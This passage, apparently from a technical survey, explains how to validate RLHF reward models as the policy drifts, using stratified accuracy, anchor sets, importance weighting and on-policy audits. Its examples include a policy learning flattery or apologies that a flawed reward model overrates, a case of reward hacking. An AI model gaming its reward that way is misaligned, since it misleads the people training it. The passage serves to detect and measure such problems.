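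An older version of the same reward model, built on a different base model, scored almost the same on the old set (76.9%) but much better on the new ones (74.5% and 73.3%). Taken at face value, the new sets showed a gap of six to seven points between the two reward models that the old set did not. Part of that gap probably comes from filtering. The team discarded a new pair whenever the existing reward model and a large vision-language model both disagreed with the human label, so it removed only pairs that the existing reward model had got wrong. This shrank the dataset by 29% for visual quality and 34% for faithfulness. If the filter was this older version and the test splits shrank by the same shares, its accuracy on the unfiltered pairs was about 53% and 48%. Developers should never filter a test split with the reward model they will test on it.

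### When the comparisons get harder

A lower score on a new batch may also mean that the new pairs are harder to judge. Over 14 batches, Touvron and colleagues had annotators rate how strongly they preferred the chosen response. The share of near-equal pairs rose sharply as the policy improved, because annotators more often had to choose between two good answers. The researchers also asked annotators to write harder prompts over time and collected more multi-turn conversations.

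The ratings strongly affect accuracy. These are the figures for the helpfulness reward model on its own test sets:

| How much better the chosen response was | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% |
| Better | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% |
| All pairs | 63.2% |

Suppose an early batch contains these four kinds in shares of 30%, 30%, 25% and 15%, and a later one in shares of 10%, 25%, 35% and 30%. A reward model with the accuracies in the table would score 67.9% on the early batch and 62.7% on the later one, a drop of about five points, even though its accuracy on each kind is unchanged.

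Stratifying by preference strength removes this effect. Developers compute the accuracy $a_s$ within each stratum $s$ and combine the results with weights $w_s$ that stay the same in every round:

$$a_{\text{fixed mix}} = \sum_s w_s\, a_s, \qquad \text{standard error} = \sqrt{\sum_s w_s^2\, \frac{a_s(1-a_s)}{n_s}}$$

Here $n_s$ is the number of test pairs in the stratum. With the early shares as weights, both batches in the example score 67.9%. The later batch's score becomes less precise because its few clear pairs now count for more. On 1,000 pairs, the interval widens from ±3.0 to ±3.3 points. Labelling a few hundred extra pairs and keeping only the clear ones for that stratum would restore the lost precision.

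Accuracy is also worth checking separately in each stratum. Touvron and colleagues tried a training loss that required a wider gap, or margin, between scores when annotators had a stronger preference. With a large margin, accuracy rose by 1.6 points on the clearest pairs and fell by 0.2 on the near-equal ones, while overall accuracy changed by only 0.4. They argue that accuracy on the clearest pairs matters most for improving the policy.

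However, preference ratings depend on the annotator's judgement, which can change over time. After three months of reading good answers, an annotator may rate a response "slightly better" when they would have rated it "significantly better" in the first week. Comparing the same stratum across rounds then means comparing pairs with different quality gaps.

### A fixed anchor set

An anchor set can detect such changes. It consists of a few hundred pairs, chosen once, that annotators relabel in every round without knowing that the pairs are old. The prompts and responses stay the same, so a systematic change in the labels must come from the annotators or their instructions.

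Annotators never agree perfectly with earlier labels, so the team needs a baseline for agreement. Suppose a second labelling of 500 anchor pairs, done straight away, agrees with the first on 75% of them, and agreement falls to 68% after a change of vendor. If the two results are treated as independent, the interval on the seven-point difference is about ±5.6 points, just narrow enough to conclude that something has changed. Detecting a smaller drift would require a larger set. If annotators now choose the shorter response in 60% of pairs, up from 50%, it is fairly clear that a shift towards shorter responses is the cause.

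Nie and colleagues say their batches did not conflict because the guidelines were consistent. Their table shows no forgetting, which supports this, since contradictory labels would have made it hard to fit one reward model to all four batches. Relabelled anchors would have tested this directly.

Anchor pairs also make comparisons between reward models more precise, because every version is tested on the same pairs. Old responses remain relevant if developers restart the policy from the fine-tuned checkpoint in each round, as in the most reliable setting that Wolf and colleagues tested. Early in each round, the policy will again give answers much like those of round 1, and a reward model that can no longer judge them correctly will push the policy in the wrong direction from the start.

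The anchor set can't replace new pairs. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) describes a loop where the policy and the reward model improve each other. When the reward model was updated using only first-round data labeled by the original reward model, the policy ended 6.3 and 3.5 points lower on two chat benchmarks, although the reward model's own measured performance did not decline significantly. The researchers suspect that such data prevents forgetting but captures little about the preferences that matter for better responses. An anchor set used as a test has the same limitation.

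### Several labels for each test pair

Label noise can hide improvement even on a fresh split, as it did when Nie and colleagues had three annotators label each pair. They trained an ordinary (pointwise) reward model and a pairwise preference model on each of three datasets, which contained only the unanimous pairs, all the labels including contradictory ones, or one random label per pair. They tested both models against single labels and against unanimous ones.

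| Training labels | Pointwise, single test label | Pointwise, unanimous | Pairwise, single test label | Pairwise, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| All labels | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random label | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

The pointwise model trained on unanimous pairs gained four points on unanimous test pairs but none on single labels. Training on noisy labels worked about as well as training on clean ones. A team that can afford extra labels should therefore use them for testing.

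Noise doesn't fully explain the missing improvement. When three people choose between two responses and are not unanimous, one of the three pairs of people agrees. If two annotators agree 63% of the time, as Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers did, all three will agree on about 45% of comparisons. A gain of four points on those comparisons should raise the overall figure by 1.8 points, unless the reward model got worse on the contested ones or sampling error hid the gain. We can't tell which happened without knowing the size of the test sets.

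Nie and colleagues call multiple reviews essential for measuring improvement, which may go too far. At three labels per pair, with 45% of pairs kept, each usable pair takes 6.7 labels. With one label per pair, the same number of labels would give a test set 6.7 times as large and reduce its sampling error by a factor of 2.6. The gain to detect would shrink by a factor of only 2.2, if accuracy on contested pairs did not change. Single labels would then be slightly better at telling two reward models apart.

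When accuracy falls on unanimous pairs, where everyone agrees, the developer can't easily blame ambiguous comparisons. A drop in the share of unanimous pairs between rounds, say from 45% to 35%, would show that the comparisons had become harder to judge.

### One round behind

Even if developers build the newest split carefully, its responses come from before the next optimisation. Nie and colleagues' four batches end on 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December, and a new version of the chat model came out exactly seven days after each. This suggests, though they don't say so, that each reward model helped to train the version released the following week. If so, the diagonal is roughly what the team could know before a release, and the entry to its right is what they could learn only from the next batch.

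In November, the diagonal scores were 72.5% on static pairs and 62.8% on interactive pairs, close to October's 72.1% and 64.4%. These scores didn't suggest a problem, but version 12, released a week later, failed in live tests. On the December batch, the same reward model scored 61.9% on static pairs and 54.6% on interactive pairs.

Past rounds give a rough forecast of accuracy on the next batch. On static pairs, accuracy fell by 15.3, 16.4 and 10.6 points between a reward model's own batch and the next, so a developer with December's 74.2% should expect roughly 58% to 64% on the following batch. This assumes that the next round changes the data about as much as the previous ones did, which would not hold under more aggressive optimisation. Measuring the actual accuracy requires fresh labels on the optimised policy's responses.

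Before new responses are labeled, a narrow spread in the reward model's scores may indicate that the responses are unfamiliar to it. *HPSv3++* measured the standard deviation of a reward model's scores among images for the same prompt. It was 3.53 for a familiar generator and 2.79 for Qwen-Image, which the reward model had never seen. After the reward model was trained on Qwen-Image pairs, the standard deviation doubled to 5.63 for Qwen-Image and barely changed for the familiar generator. But the spread may also be narrow because the responses are alike, which becomes more likely as a policy converges.

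### Wear from repeated selection

A test split also becomes less reliable each time developers use it to choose something. Suppose 20 reward models all have a true accuracy of 75% and a team tests them on the same 1,000 pairs. The standard error of each measured accuracy is 1.37 points, and the highest of 20 independent normal draws lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring model will therefore look about 2.5 points more accurate than it is.

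In practice the candidates share most of their data and make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse*, compared 66 image classifiers on the ImageNet benchmark. On average, two classifiers were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent, which is a correlation of about 0.6. If the reward models were that similar, the winner in the example would look 1.6 points better than it is.

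Choosing among candidates fixed in advance is the mild case. Developers usually look at the results, adjust the training and test again, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes as a closed feedback loop between the practitioner and the test set. For $k$ models and $n$ test points, Mania and colleagues give the possible error as

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log k}{n}} \;\;\text{for models fixed in advance}, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{k}{n}} \;\;\text{for models chosen adaptively, at worst}$$

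up to constant factors. With 100 models and 1,000 pairs, the first expression is 0.07 and the second 0.32.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how an honest analyst can get a misleading test score by reusing held-out data. Their simulated analyst has 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random features and a random binary label. She keeps the features whose correlation with the label has the same sign in both sets, builds a classifier from the 500 most strongly correlated, and tests it on the held-out set. It scores over 63%, though no classifier's true accuracy can exceed 50%. Testing many data mixtures or loss functions on one preference split, then combining those that seemed to help, reuses the split in the same way.

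Their remedy, an algorithm called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst can learn from the held-out set. It compares each model's training score with its held-out score. If the two are close, it returns only the training score. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with a little random noise and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, the analyst retires the held-out set. In the simulation, this prevented the false 63%. But the threshold was four points, so a reported score could be off by that much, more than the usual difference between two candidate reward models.

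Test-set overfitting on this scale seems to be rare on public benchmarks. Mania and colleagues cite replications in which researchers built new test sets for ImageNet and another image benchmark. Scores dropped, but the models that led on the old sets still led on the new ones. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) cites a study of about a hundred machine-learning competitions that also found little overfitting to the test data. Preference data may be somewhat more vulnerable. According to *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019), having many possible labels makes a test set harder to overfit, and a preference pair has only two. Preference splits are also often much smaller than ImageNet's test set of 50,000 images.

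For most teams, it is enough to choose the reward model on one half of the split and score only the winner on the other half. The reusable-holdout guarantees hold only when all the data comes from one unchanging distribution, so they don't cover staleness. In Nie and colleagues' table, staleness and the other changes between batches lowered scores on static pairs by 11 to 16 points, several times the likely effect of wear. Every new round also brings an unused split, so developers need to ration only the anchor set, which they can't replace without losing the comparison with earlier rounds.

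## Importance weighting: reusing old comparisons for a new policy

Even the newest test split comes from a policy that optimisation has since changed, and replacing the split requires new labels. Importance weighting lets developers reuse the old test pairs instead. They weight each pair by how much more or less likely the current policy is to produce it than the old policy was. In principle, the weighted accuracy then matches the accuracy on pairs from the current policy.

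### The weight of a pair

The probability of a labelled pair is the product of the three factors introduced earlier, for the prompt, the two responses and the label. To get the importance weight, developers divide this product under the new policy by the same product under the old one. If the prompts and the labelling have not changed, those factors cancel, which leaves

$$w = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y' \mid x)}$$

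Ackermann and colleagues derive this weight for training reward models, but it works the same way for testing them. Let $c_i$ be 1 if the reward model ranks pair $i$ correctly and 0 if it doesn't. The weighted accuracy is

$$\hat a = \frac{\sum_i w_i c_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Dividing by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights would give an unbiased estimate, but it could exceed 100%. The version above can't exceed 100%, and its bias disappears as the test set grows.

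In the flattery example, the share of flattering answers rose from 1% to 29%. If nothing else changed, the probability ratio is 29 for a flattering answer and about 0.72 for any other.

| Flattering responses in the pair | Share of old pairs | Weight | Share of current pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.01% | 0.51 | 50.4% |
| One | 1.98% | 20.8 | 41.2% |
| Two | 0.01% | 841 | 8.4% |

A set of 1,000 old pairs will usually contain about 980 of the first kind, 20 of the second and none of the third. The flawed reward model gets 80% of ordinary pairs right and 30% of pairs with flattery. Its weighted accuracy is about 57%, which is close to its true accuracy of 55% on current output and far below its unweighted accuracy of 79% on the old set. The 95% interval around the weighted figure is wide, about ±11 points, but it clearly excludes 79%.

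Weighting also corrects the choice between reward models. On the unweighted set, the rival model that kept the flaw scores 80.5% and the repaired model scores 80%. With weights, the flawed model drops to 58% and the repaired model stays at 80%.

Importance weighting predates RLHF. In *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007) studied the case where test inputs follow a different distribution from training inputs. Ordinary cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training data for testing, is biased in this case. Their fix is to weight each validation error by the importance of its input (*A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, 2024). The weighted loss is unbiased for any fixed model (*A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, 2020). A reward model counts as fixed if developers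 finished it before looking at the test set. If they picked it because it did well on that set, its weighted score is too high for the same reason an unweighted score would be.

### What has to be true

Developers need the probability of each complete response under both policies, so they must save every policy that supplied test pairs and record how they sampled from it, because a different sampling temperature changes the probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation of their method. Pairs from vendors or public datasets often come without the model that generated them. The problem also affects batches that mix responses from several sources, like those for Nie and colleagues' social chat model.

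Weighting by the new policy's probability alone doesn't solve this. Weighted preference optimisation, a 2024 variant of DPO, uses these weights in training. Ackermann and colleagues show that the weights are correct only if the old policy gave every response the same probability. Otherwise, short and generic answers get large weights because they are probable under every policy.

The prompts and the labelling must also stay the same. If labellers become stricter, the weights don't change, so the weighted accuracy still measures agreement with the old standards. In a conversation, the weight of a pair at turn five must also include the probability ratios of the model's four earlier replies.

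The old policy must also have been able to produce everything the new policy produces. Language models satisfy this condition in theory, as Ackermann and colleagues point out, but many sampling methods break it by discarding the least likely tokens at each step.

Even where the condition holds, very rare responses will be missing from the test set. The weights can only change how much each pair in the set counts, so the estimate doesn't cover the missing responses.

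A response that was rare under the old policy can get a large weight, which increases the number of comparisons needed to guarantee the same accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues bound how much worse a reward model trained on $n$ weighted comparisons can be than the best possible one for the new policy. The bound is proportional to the largest weight and, for standard model classes, shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the largest weight doubles, keeping the same bound therefore takes about four times as many comparisons.

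### Effective sample size

If a few pairs carry most of the weight, a large test set gives an imprecise estimate. The effective sample size measures this:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size, $n_{\text{eff}}$, equals the number of pairs when all weights are equal and falls towards 1 as one pair dominates the weights. The standard error of the weighted accuracy is roughly $\sqrt{a(1-a)/n_{\text{eff}}}$. The 1,000 pairs in the flattery example have an effective sample size of about 95.

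Even that figure is too optimistic, because an effective sample size calculated from the test set can't account for pairs missing from it. Pairs with two flattering responses make up 8% of the current policy's pairs but will probably not appear among 1,000 old ones. With enough data to include them, the effective share would settle at 1.3%, or 13 pairs per thousand.

In a simple model, the usable share shrinks exponentially with the KL divergence $K$ of the new policy from the old one. Suppose the logarithm of a response's probability ratio is normally distributed under the old policy, with variance $s^2$. The ratios must average 1, so the logarithm has mean $-s^2/2$. Then $K = s^2/2$, and the average squared ratio is $e^{s^2} = e^{2K}$. The usable share of single responses is the reciprocal, $e^{-2K}$. The weight of a pair is the product of two ratios, so the usable share of pairs is $e^{-4K}$.

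| Movement per response | Usable share of single responses | Usable share of pairs | Value of 10,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 nats | 61% | 37% | 3,679 |
| 0.5 nats | 37% | 14% | 1,353 |
| 1 nat | 14% | 1.8% | 183 |
| 2 nats | 1.8% | 0.03% | 3 |

When the current policy's KL divergence from the old one is 2 nats, 10,000 old labelled pairs give an effective sample size of about three. Half of the current policy's pairs would have an importance weight above 55, but only about 23 of the 10,000 old pairs do. An effective sample size of 1,000 would require about three million old labelled pairs.

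Two nats is a small change for a language model. A 200-token response reaches it if the policy changes by an average of 0.01 nats per token. Real log ratios aren't exactly normal, but other distributions don't help much, because the usable share of pairs can never exceed $e^{-2K}$. This bound follows from the same inequality that limited the coefficient $C$ earlier. At 10 nats, the bound is two in a billion.

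### Clipping, flattening and relative weights

Statisticians have several ways to stop a few pairs from dominating. Clipping replaces every weight above a limit $c$ with $c$. Flattening raises each weight to a power $\eta$ between 0 and 1, so that $\eta = 1$ leaves the weights alone and $\eta = 0$ makes them all equal. Relative weights compare the new policy's pairs with a mixture of old and new ones:

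$$w_\alpha = \frac{w}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,w}$$

No relative weight can exceed $1/(1-\alpha)$, which is 10 when $\alpha$ is 0.9.

All three methods make the estimate more stable by moving it back towards the unweighted figure. On the 1,000 pairs of the flattery example, they give these results:

| Weighting | Ordinary pair | Pair with flattery | Estimated accuracy | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
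| None | 1 | 1 | 79% | 1,000 |
| Full weights | 0.51 | 20.8 | 57% | 95 |
| Clipped at 5 | 0.51 | 5 | 72% | 480 |
| Flattened, $\eta = 0.5$ | 0.72 | 4.6 | 74% | 685 |
| Relative, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.54 | 7.0 | 70% | 355 |
| Flattened, $\eta = 0.001$ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 79% | 1,000 |

The true figure is 55%, so every gain in effective sample size here comes with a more flattering and less accurate estimate. The bias will often go in this direction in RLHF because optimisation increases the share of responses that the reward model overrates, and these methods reduce the weight of those responses. A developer who reports only the effective sample size would prefer the last row, which is the same as not weighting.

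### Weighting the reward model's training

The most prominent use of importance weights in RLHF is for training. In off-policy corrected reward modelling, Ackermann and colleagues first train a policy with PPO against an ordinary reward model for 100,000 samples. They then calculate each old comparison's weight under the new policy, retrain the reward model on the weighted comparisons, and continue PPO against the retrained model, without using new labels at any stage.

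In the two-dimensional toy problem described earlier, the reward model retrained with full weights was more accurate near the current policy. The policy came close to the optimum after three stages, while ordinary PPO stagnated.

The language-model experiments used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label about 278,000 pairs and to measure how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response.

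| Task and policy | Ordinary RL | Two stages | Three stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summarisation, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Summarisation, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

The first row averages three random seeds, with standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points, and the other rows come from single runs. The staged method beat ordinary RL in every setting with modest extra computation. Three stages took 653 minutes instead of 549, including about ten minutes per stage for the weights.

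However, the method changes more than the reward model. In each new stage, the KL penalty measures distance from the latest policy instead of the original one, which lets the policy move further. Each stage also resets the value function, PPO's running estimate of expected reward. Ackermann and colleagues tested these changes separately on the 1-billion-parameter summariser, with one seed each.

| Training | Win rate |
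|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO with the value function and optimiser reset | 60.0% |
| PPO with the changed KL reference | 67.5% |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6% |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7% |

Changing only the KL reference and keeping the original reward model gained 7.9 points, compared with 9.0 for the two-stage method and 12.1 for the three-stage one. That leaves roughly one to four points for the retrained reward model, and differences of this size could easily arise between random seeds.

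The weights can explain very little of what remains, because the researchers flattened them by raising them to the power of 0.001. For a pair $e^{100}$ times as probable under the new policy, this alone would give a weight of only $e^{0.1} \approx 1.105$. They also used relative weights with $\alpha = 0.9$, which cap the ratio at 10 before flattening, so the largest possible weight was 1.002. A pair that had become $e^{100}$ times *less* probable had a weight of 0.905. The weighted training set was therefore almost the same as the original.

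Ackermann and colleagues defend the exponent by arguing that, for chat responses of 106 tokens, it roughly averages the probability ratio per token. But a per-token average would need an exponent of about 1/106, or 0.009, which is nine times the one they use.

Their own comparison of exponents also shows no sign that stronger weights help. With two stages and no cap, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, against 64.4% for PPO. At 0.03, a 100-nat log ratio becomes a weight of 20, so the weights differed greatly between these runs, but the win rates were similar.

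Retraining may also help because a second reward model trained on the same data can make somewhat different mistakes, so a policy that has learned to exploit the first one loses part of its advantage. Coste and colleagues' five reward models, which differed only in their random seed, varied in whether they were overoptimised. Until someone runs the same experiment but retrains the reward model with equal weights, the results are good evidence for training in stages but weak evidence for importance weighting.

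This matters even more for validation, because a validation estimate depends on the weights alone, while a training method can succeed through its other components. With an exponent of 0.001, a reward model's weighted accuracy would be almost identical to its accuracy on the old test set.

### A benchmark of five policies

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) directly tested importance weights as a way to evaluate a new policy with old data. It estimated the policy's average quality, not a reward model's accuracy, so each weight was a single probability ratio. This is easier than reweighting preference pairs, where each weight is a product of two ratios.

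The researchers took 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people chat with anonymous models, and collected responses from five policies. The base policy was the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. The others were a clone of it with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and a policy instructed to be unhelpful. GPT-5 scored every response, and the researchers treated its scores as the truth. GPT-4.1 nano, a much cheaper model, also scored every response, and the researchers used a sample of the GPT-5 scores to correct its ratings.

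Estimates made from the base policy's responses with ordinary importance weights ordered 38% of the pairs of policies correctly, where guessing would get 50%. Stabilising the weights raised this to 47%. The stabilised version replaces the weights with smooth rising or falling functions of the judge's score and mixes these to reduce the variance. Scoring fresh responses from each policy with the corrected judge ordered 94% of the pairs correctly. Combining fresh responses with importance weights did no better than fresh responses alone.

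| Policy | Effective share, ordinary weights | Effective share, stabilised weights | Old responses typical of this policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

With ordinary weights, the 4,961 responses had an effective sample size of only 20 to 35 for every policy except the clone. Stabilising the weights raised the effective sample size but did not fix the ranking. When the effective sample size is 95% of the actual one, the weights vary by only about 22% around their average, so the estimate for the new policy is close to a plain average of the base policy's scores. If all the policies get nearly the same estimate, their order is close to random.

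This probably also explains why the stabilised estimates had surprisingly small errors. With the unhelpful policy left out, they were typically off by 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as the estimates from fresh responses. The remaining policies were similar in quality, so giving each of them the base policy's average would produce small errors but no useful ranking. A developer choosing between two similar reward models would have the same problem.

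### The coverage bound

Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure with a lower limit on the standard error. Take a region of responses that are typical of the new policy. Let $a$ be the share of the new policy's responses in that region, $b$ the share of the old policy's responses in it, $n$ the number of old responses and $\sigma$ the smallest standard deviation of the scores there for any given response. Then

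$$\text{standard error} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma\, a}{\sqrt{b\,n}}\,\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$$

The first part arises because only the $bn$ old responses inside the region provide information about it. If $a$ is 90% and $b$ is 1%, the standard error is at least nine times what $n$ fresh responses with the same noise would give. The term $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spread their responses within the region, and is zero if they spread them identically.

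This limit applies to estimates that use the true probability ratios. Smoothing the weights can reduce the standard error, but only because the result no longer estimates the new policy's quality.

To estimate $b$, the researchers calculate how improbable each response is under the new policy, averaged over its tokens. The typical region contains every response whose average is below the 90th percentile for the new policy's own responses, which fixes $a$ at 90%. The last column of the table shows the share of old responses in this region. The researchers advise against relying on weighted estimates when this share is below 70%, and only the clone met that threshold. They set it for detecting differences of about 0.02 with 5,000 prompts.

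The diagnostic is more useful for ruling out weighting than for approving it. The policy with a different system prompt had 49% coverage, which by itself would multiply the standard error by only 1.3. Landesberg and Narayan report a total inflation of about 60 times, so nearly all of it must come from the mismatch within the region. Of the three policies that failed, this one had the best coverage but the largest inflation.

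Preference pairs would do worse on both counts. If 19% of old responses are typical of the new policy, only about 4% of old pairs contain two such responses.

Coverage was poor, and the calculated probabilities were also unreliable. The clone is the same model as the base policy, so its probability ratios should all be 1 and its effective share should be 100%, but it was 26%. Landesberg and Narayan suspect mismatched tokenisation and inconsistent results from the company hosting the models. If the errors in the log ratios were normally distributed, a standard deviation of about 1.2 nats per response would be enough to cause this. The effective share for pairs would then be about 7%, even with no change in the policy.

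Developers who run their own models can calculate the probabilities more reliably. But the researchers could not separate the effect of errors in the probabilities from that of poor coverage, so their benchmark doesn't show how well weighting would work with exact probabilities.

### Best-of-N, where the weights are known

Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, avoid response probabilities altogether. Best-of-N sampling keeps a response only if it scores higher than the other $N-1$. If a response outscores a fraction $F$ of the original policy's responses, and ties are negligible, its weight is

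$$w = N F^{\,N-1}$$

Developers can estimate $F$ by drawing more responses to the same prompt and scoring them. No weight can exceed $N$, so importance weighting is easier here than in RL, where the weights have no such limit.

The experiments used grade-school math problems with checkable answers, three small language models and two reward models. For each of 3,973 prompts, the researchers revealed whether one randomly chosen response was correct and used 511 other responses to estimate its rank. They then estimated how often best-of-N would answer correctly.

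At $N = 1$, where all weights are equal, the effective sample size was the full 3,973. It fell to roughly 25 by $N = 256$ and roughly 10 by $N = 512$, close to what the formula predicts. The average squared weight is $N^2/(2N-1)$, so the usable share is roughly $2/N$, or 31 responses at $N = 256$. For preference pairs, the share would be about $4/N^2$, so 3,973 pairs would give an effective sample size below one at $N = 256$.

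The weighted estimates at $N = 256$ were nearly unbiased, with average errors of at most one percentage point, but their 95% intervals extended 31 to 37 points on either side. Even with good weights, importance weighting is therefore too imprecise at this distance to be useful for most decisions.

A doubly robust estimate reduces the noise. It starts from a model's predictions $\hat\mu$ of whether each response is correct and uses the weighted data only to correct the predictions:

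$$\hat V = \text{average prediction for the new policy} + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i\,\big(y_i - \hat\mu_i\big)$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 if response $i$ was correct and 0 otherwise. If the predictions are good, the remaining errors are small, so large weights distort the estimate less. The intervals shrank to 7 to 18 points on either side, but they contained the true value only 75% to 90% of the time instead of 95%. The predictions alone were off by 1 to 10 points, and their intervals never contained the true value.

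The same construction could in principle validate a reward model. A language model would predict the human label on fresh pairs, and weighted old labels would correct its mistakes. The correction would still depend on a few old pairs once the policy had moved far from the one that generated them.

This noise can also lead to bad decisions. For one combination of language model and reward model, best-of-N made answers worse at every $N$ tested above 1, yet picking the $N$ with the highest weighted estimate led to a harmful choice in 77 of 100 runs. When Schweisthal and colleagues required the lower confidence limit of the improvement to be above zero, only one run led to a harmful choice. A developer comparing reward models on a weighted test set could use the same rule and keep the current reward model unless the lower confidence limit of the difference favours its replacement.

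### Where weighting can still work

Landesberg and Narayan expect weighting to remain viable for near-identical policies, short outputs and choices among a few tools, all of which keep the probability ratios close to 1. In iterated RLHF, weighting works best early in a round, before the policy has moved far from the one that produced the newest test split. Under the normal model, 10,000 pairs are still as informative as 100 at 1.15 nats per response, which gives an interval of about ±8.5 points at 75% accuracy. Weighting is also viable for best-of-N with a small $N$. At $N = 4$, the usable share of pairs is 19%.

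The effective sample size is useful even when the weighted accuracy is not, because calculating it takes no labels. A developer can compute it at every checkpoint to see when the old test set stops being informative about the current policy. The calculation has to use the raw weights, since clipping or flattening them raises the effective sample size without adding information. A low value is a reliable sign that the test set is no longer informative, but the value can stay high even when the current policy shows new behaviour that the test set doesn't contain.

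Another option is to weight by broad categories instead of exact wording. A policy's phrasing changes in many ways that affect the full probability ratio but not the reward model's accuracy. The flattery table avoided this problem by using only the share of flattering answers, which a developer could estimate by running a classifier on fresh, unlabelled responses. Length, language and refusals would work the same way. The estimate is right only if the reward model's accuracy within each category has stayed the same. If the current policy flatters in a new way that the reward model judges even less accurately, category weights won't reflect the drop in accuracy.

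Adding some labelled pairs from the current policy avoids the worst of the problem by capping the weights. If a tenth of the test set comes from the current policy, the relative weight with $\alpha = 0.9$ is the exact weight for the combined set, and no pair's weight can exceed 10. The old pairs add precision if the two policies still overlap; otherwise, their weights are near zero and the effective sample size falls to the number of fresh pairs.

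## On-policy audits: labelling samples from the current policy

Old test pairs contain too few responses like the current policy's, and reweighting them cannot supply the missing ones. In an on-policy audit, developers sample new responses from the current policy, have a trusted source judge them, and compare the judgements with the reward model's scores.

Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, gives a bound on how far a test on fixed responses can mislead. Let $\pi$ be the current policy, $q$ the distribution that supplied the fixed responses, and $\ell$ any loss between 0 and $L$. If the prompts are the same, then

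$$\Big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\ell] - \mathbb{E}_{q}[\ell]\Big| \;\le\; 2L\,\mathrm{TV}(\pi, q)$$

The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same set of responses. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. The factor of 2 is unnecessary when the loss can't be negative. In the flattery example, the distance between old and current pairs is 0.48, so accuracy could differ by up to 48 points, and it differed by 24. For policies that barely overlap, the bound is close to 100 points and rules out almost nothing.

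Fixed responses also can't show how often a policy refuses, asks a clarifying question or answers outright. Razeghi points out that these choices appear only when the policy writes its own responses.

### Running an audit

The procedure has five steps:

1. Freeze a checkpoint of the policy, so that all the labels describe the same model.
2. Draw prompts at random from current use.
3. Sample fresh responses with the same settings as in deployment.
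4. Have a trusted source judge them without seeing the reward model's scores or which model wrote each response.
5. Score the same responses with the reward model and compare the results.

Auditing responses to prompts from current use shows whether the reward model accurately scores what users now see. During optimisation, however, the reward model scores responses to the training prompts. If the two sets of prompts differ much, developers need a sample from each.

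In a multi-turn conversation, the frozen policy should generate every assistant reply. Replaying an old conversation and sampling only the last reply tests the policy on a prompt that contains an earlier policy's replies.

An audit doesn't always need extra labels, because in iterated RLHF the comparisons for round $k+1$ come from $\pi_k$, the policy that needs auditing. Developers can score those pairs with the round-$k$ reward model before training on them. The entries just to the right of the diagonal in Nie and colleagues' table are roughly this kind of audit, but they came after the release. Labelling the first few hundred pairs before the release would have given similar information early enough to act on.

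### Accuracy, over-scoring and win rate

An audit can measure the reward model's pairwise accuracy on current responses, how much it overrates the policy's responses on average (average over-scoring), and how often the trusted source prefers the current policy's response to one from an earlier checkpoint (the win rate).

A reward model can do well on pairwise accuracy and badly on average over-scoring, or the reverse. Suppose the policy has learned to open every response with an apology, and the reward model adds a point for it. The reward model now overrates everything the policy writes, but pairwise accuracy doesn't change because both responses in each pair get the extra point. If the reward model instead overrates half of the responses and underrates the other half by the same amount, average over-scoring is zero but many pairs are in the wrong order.

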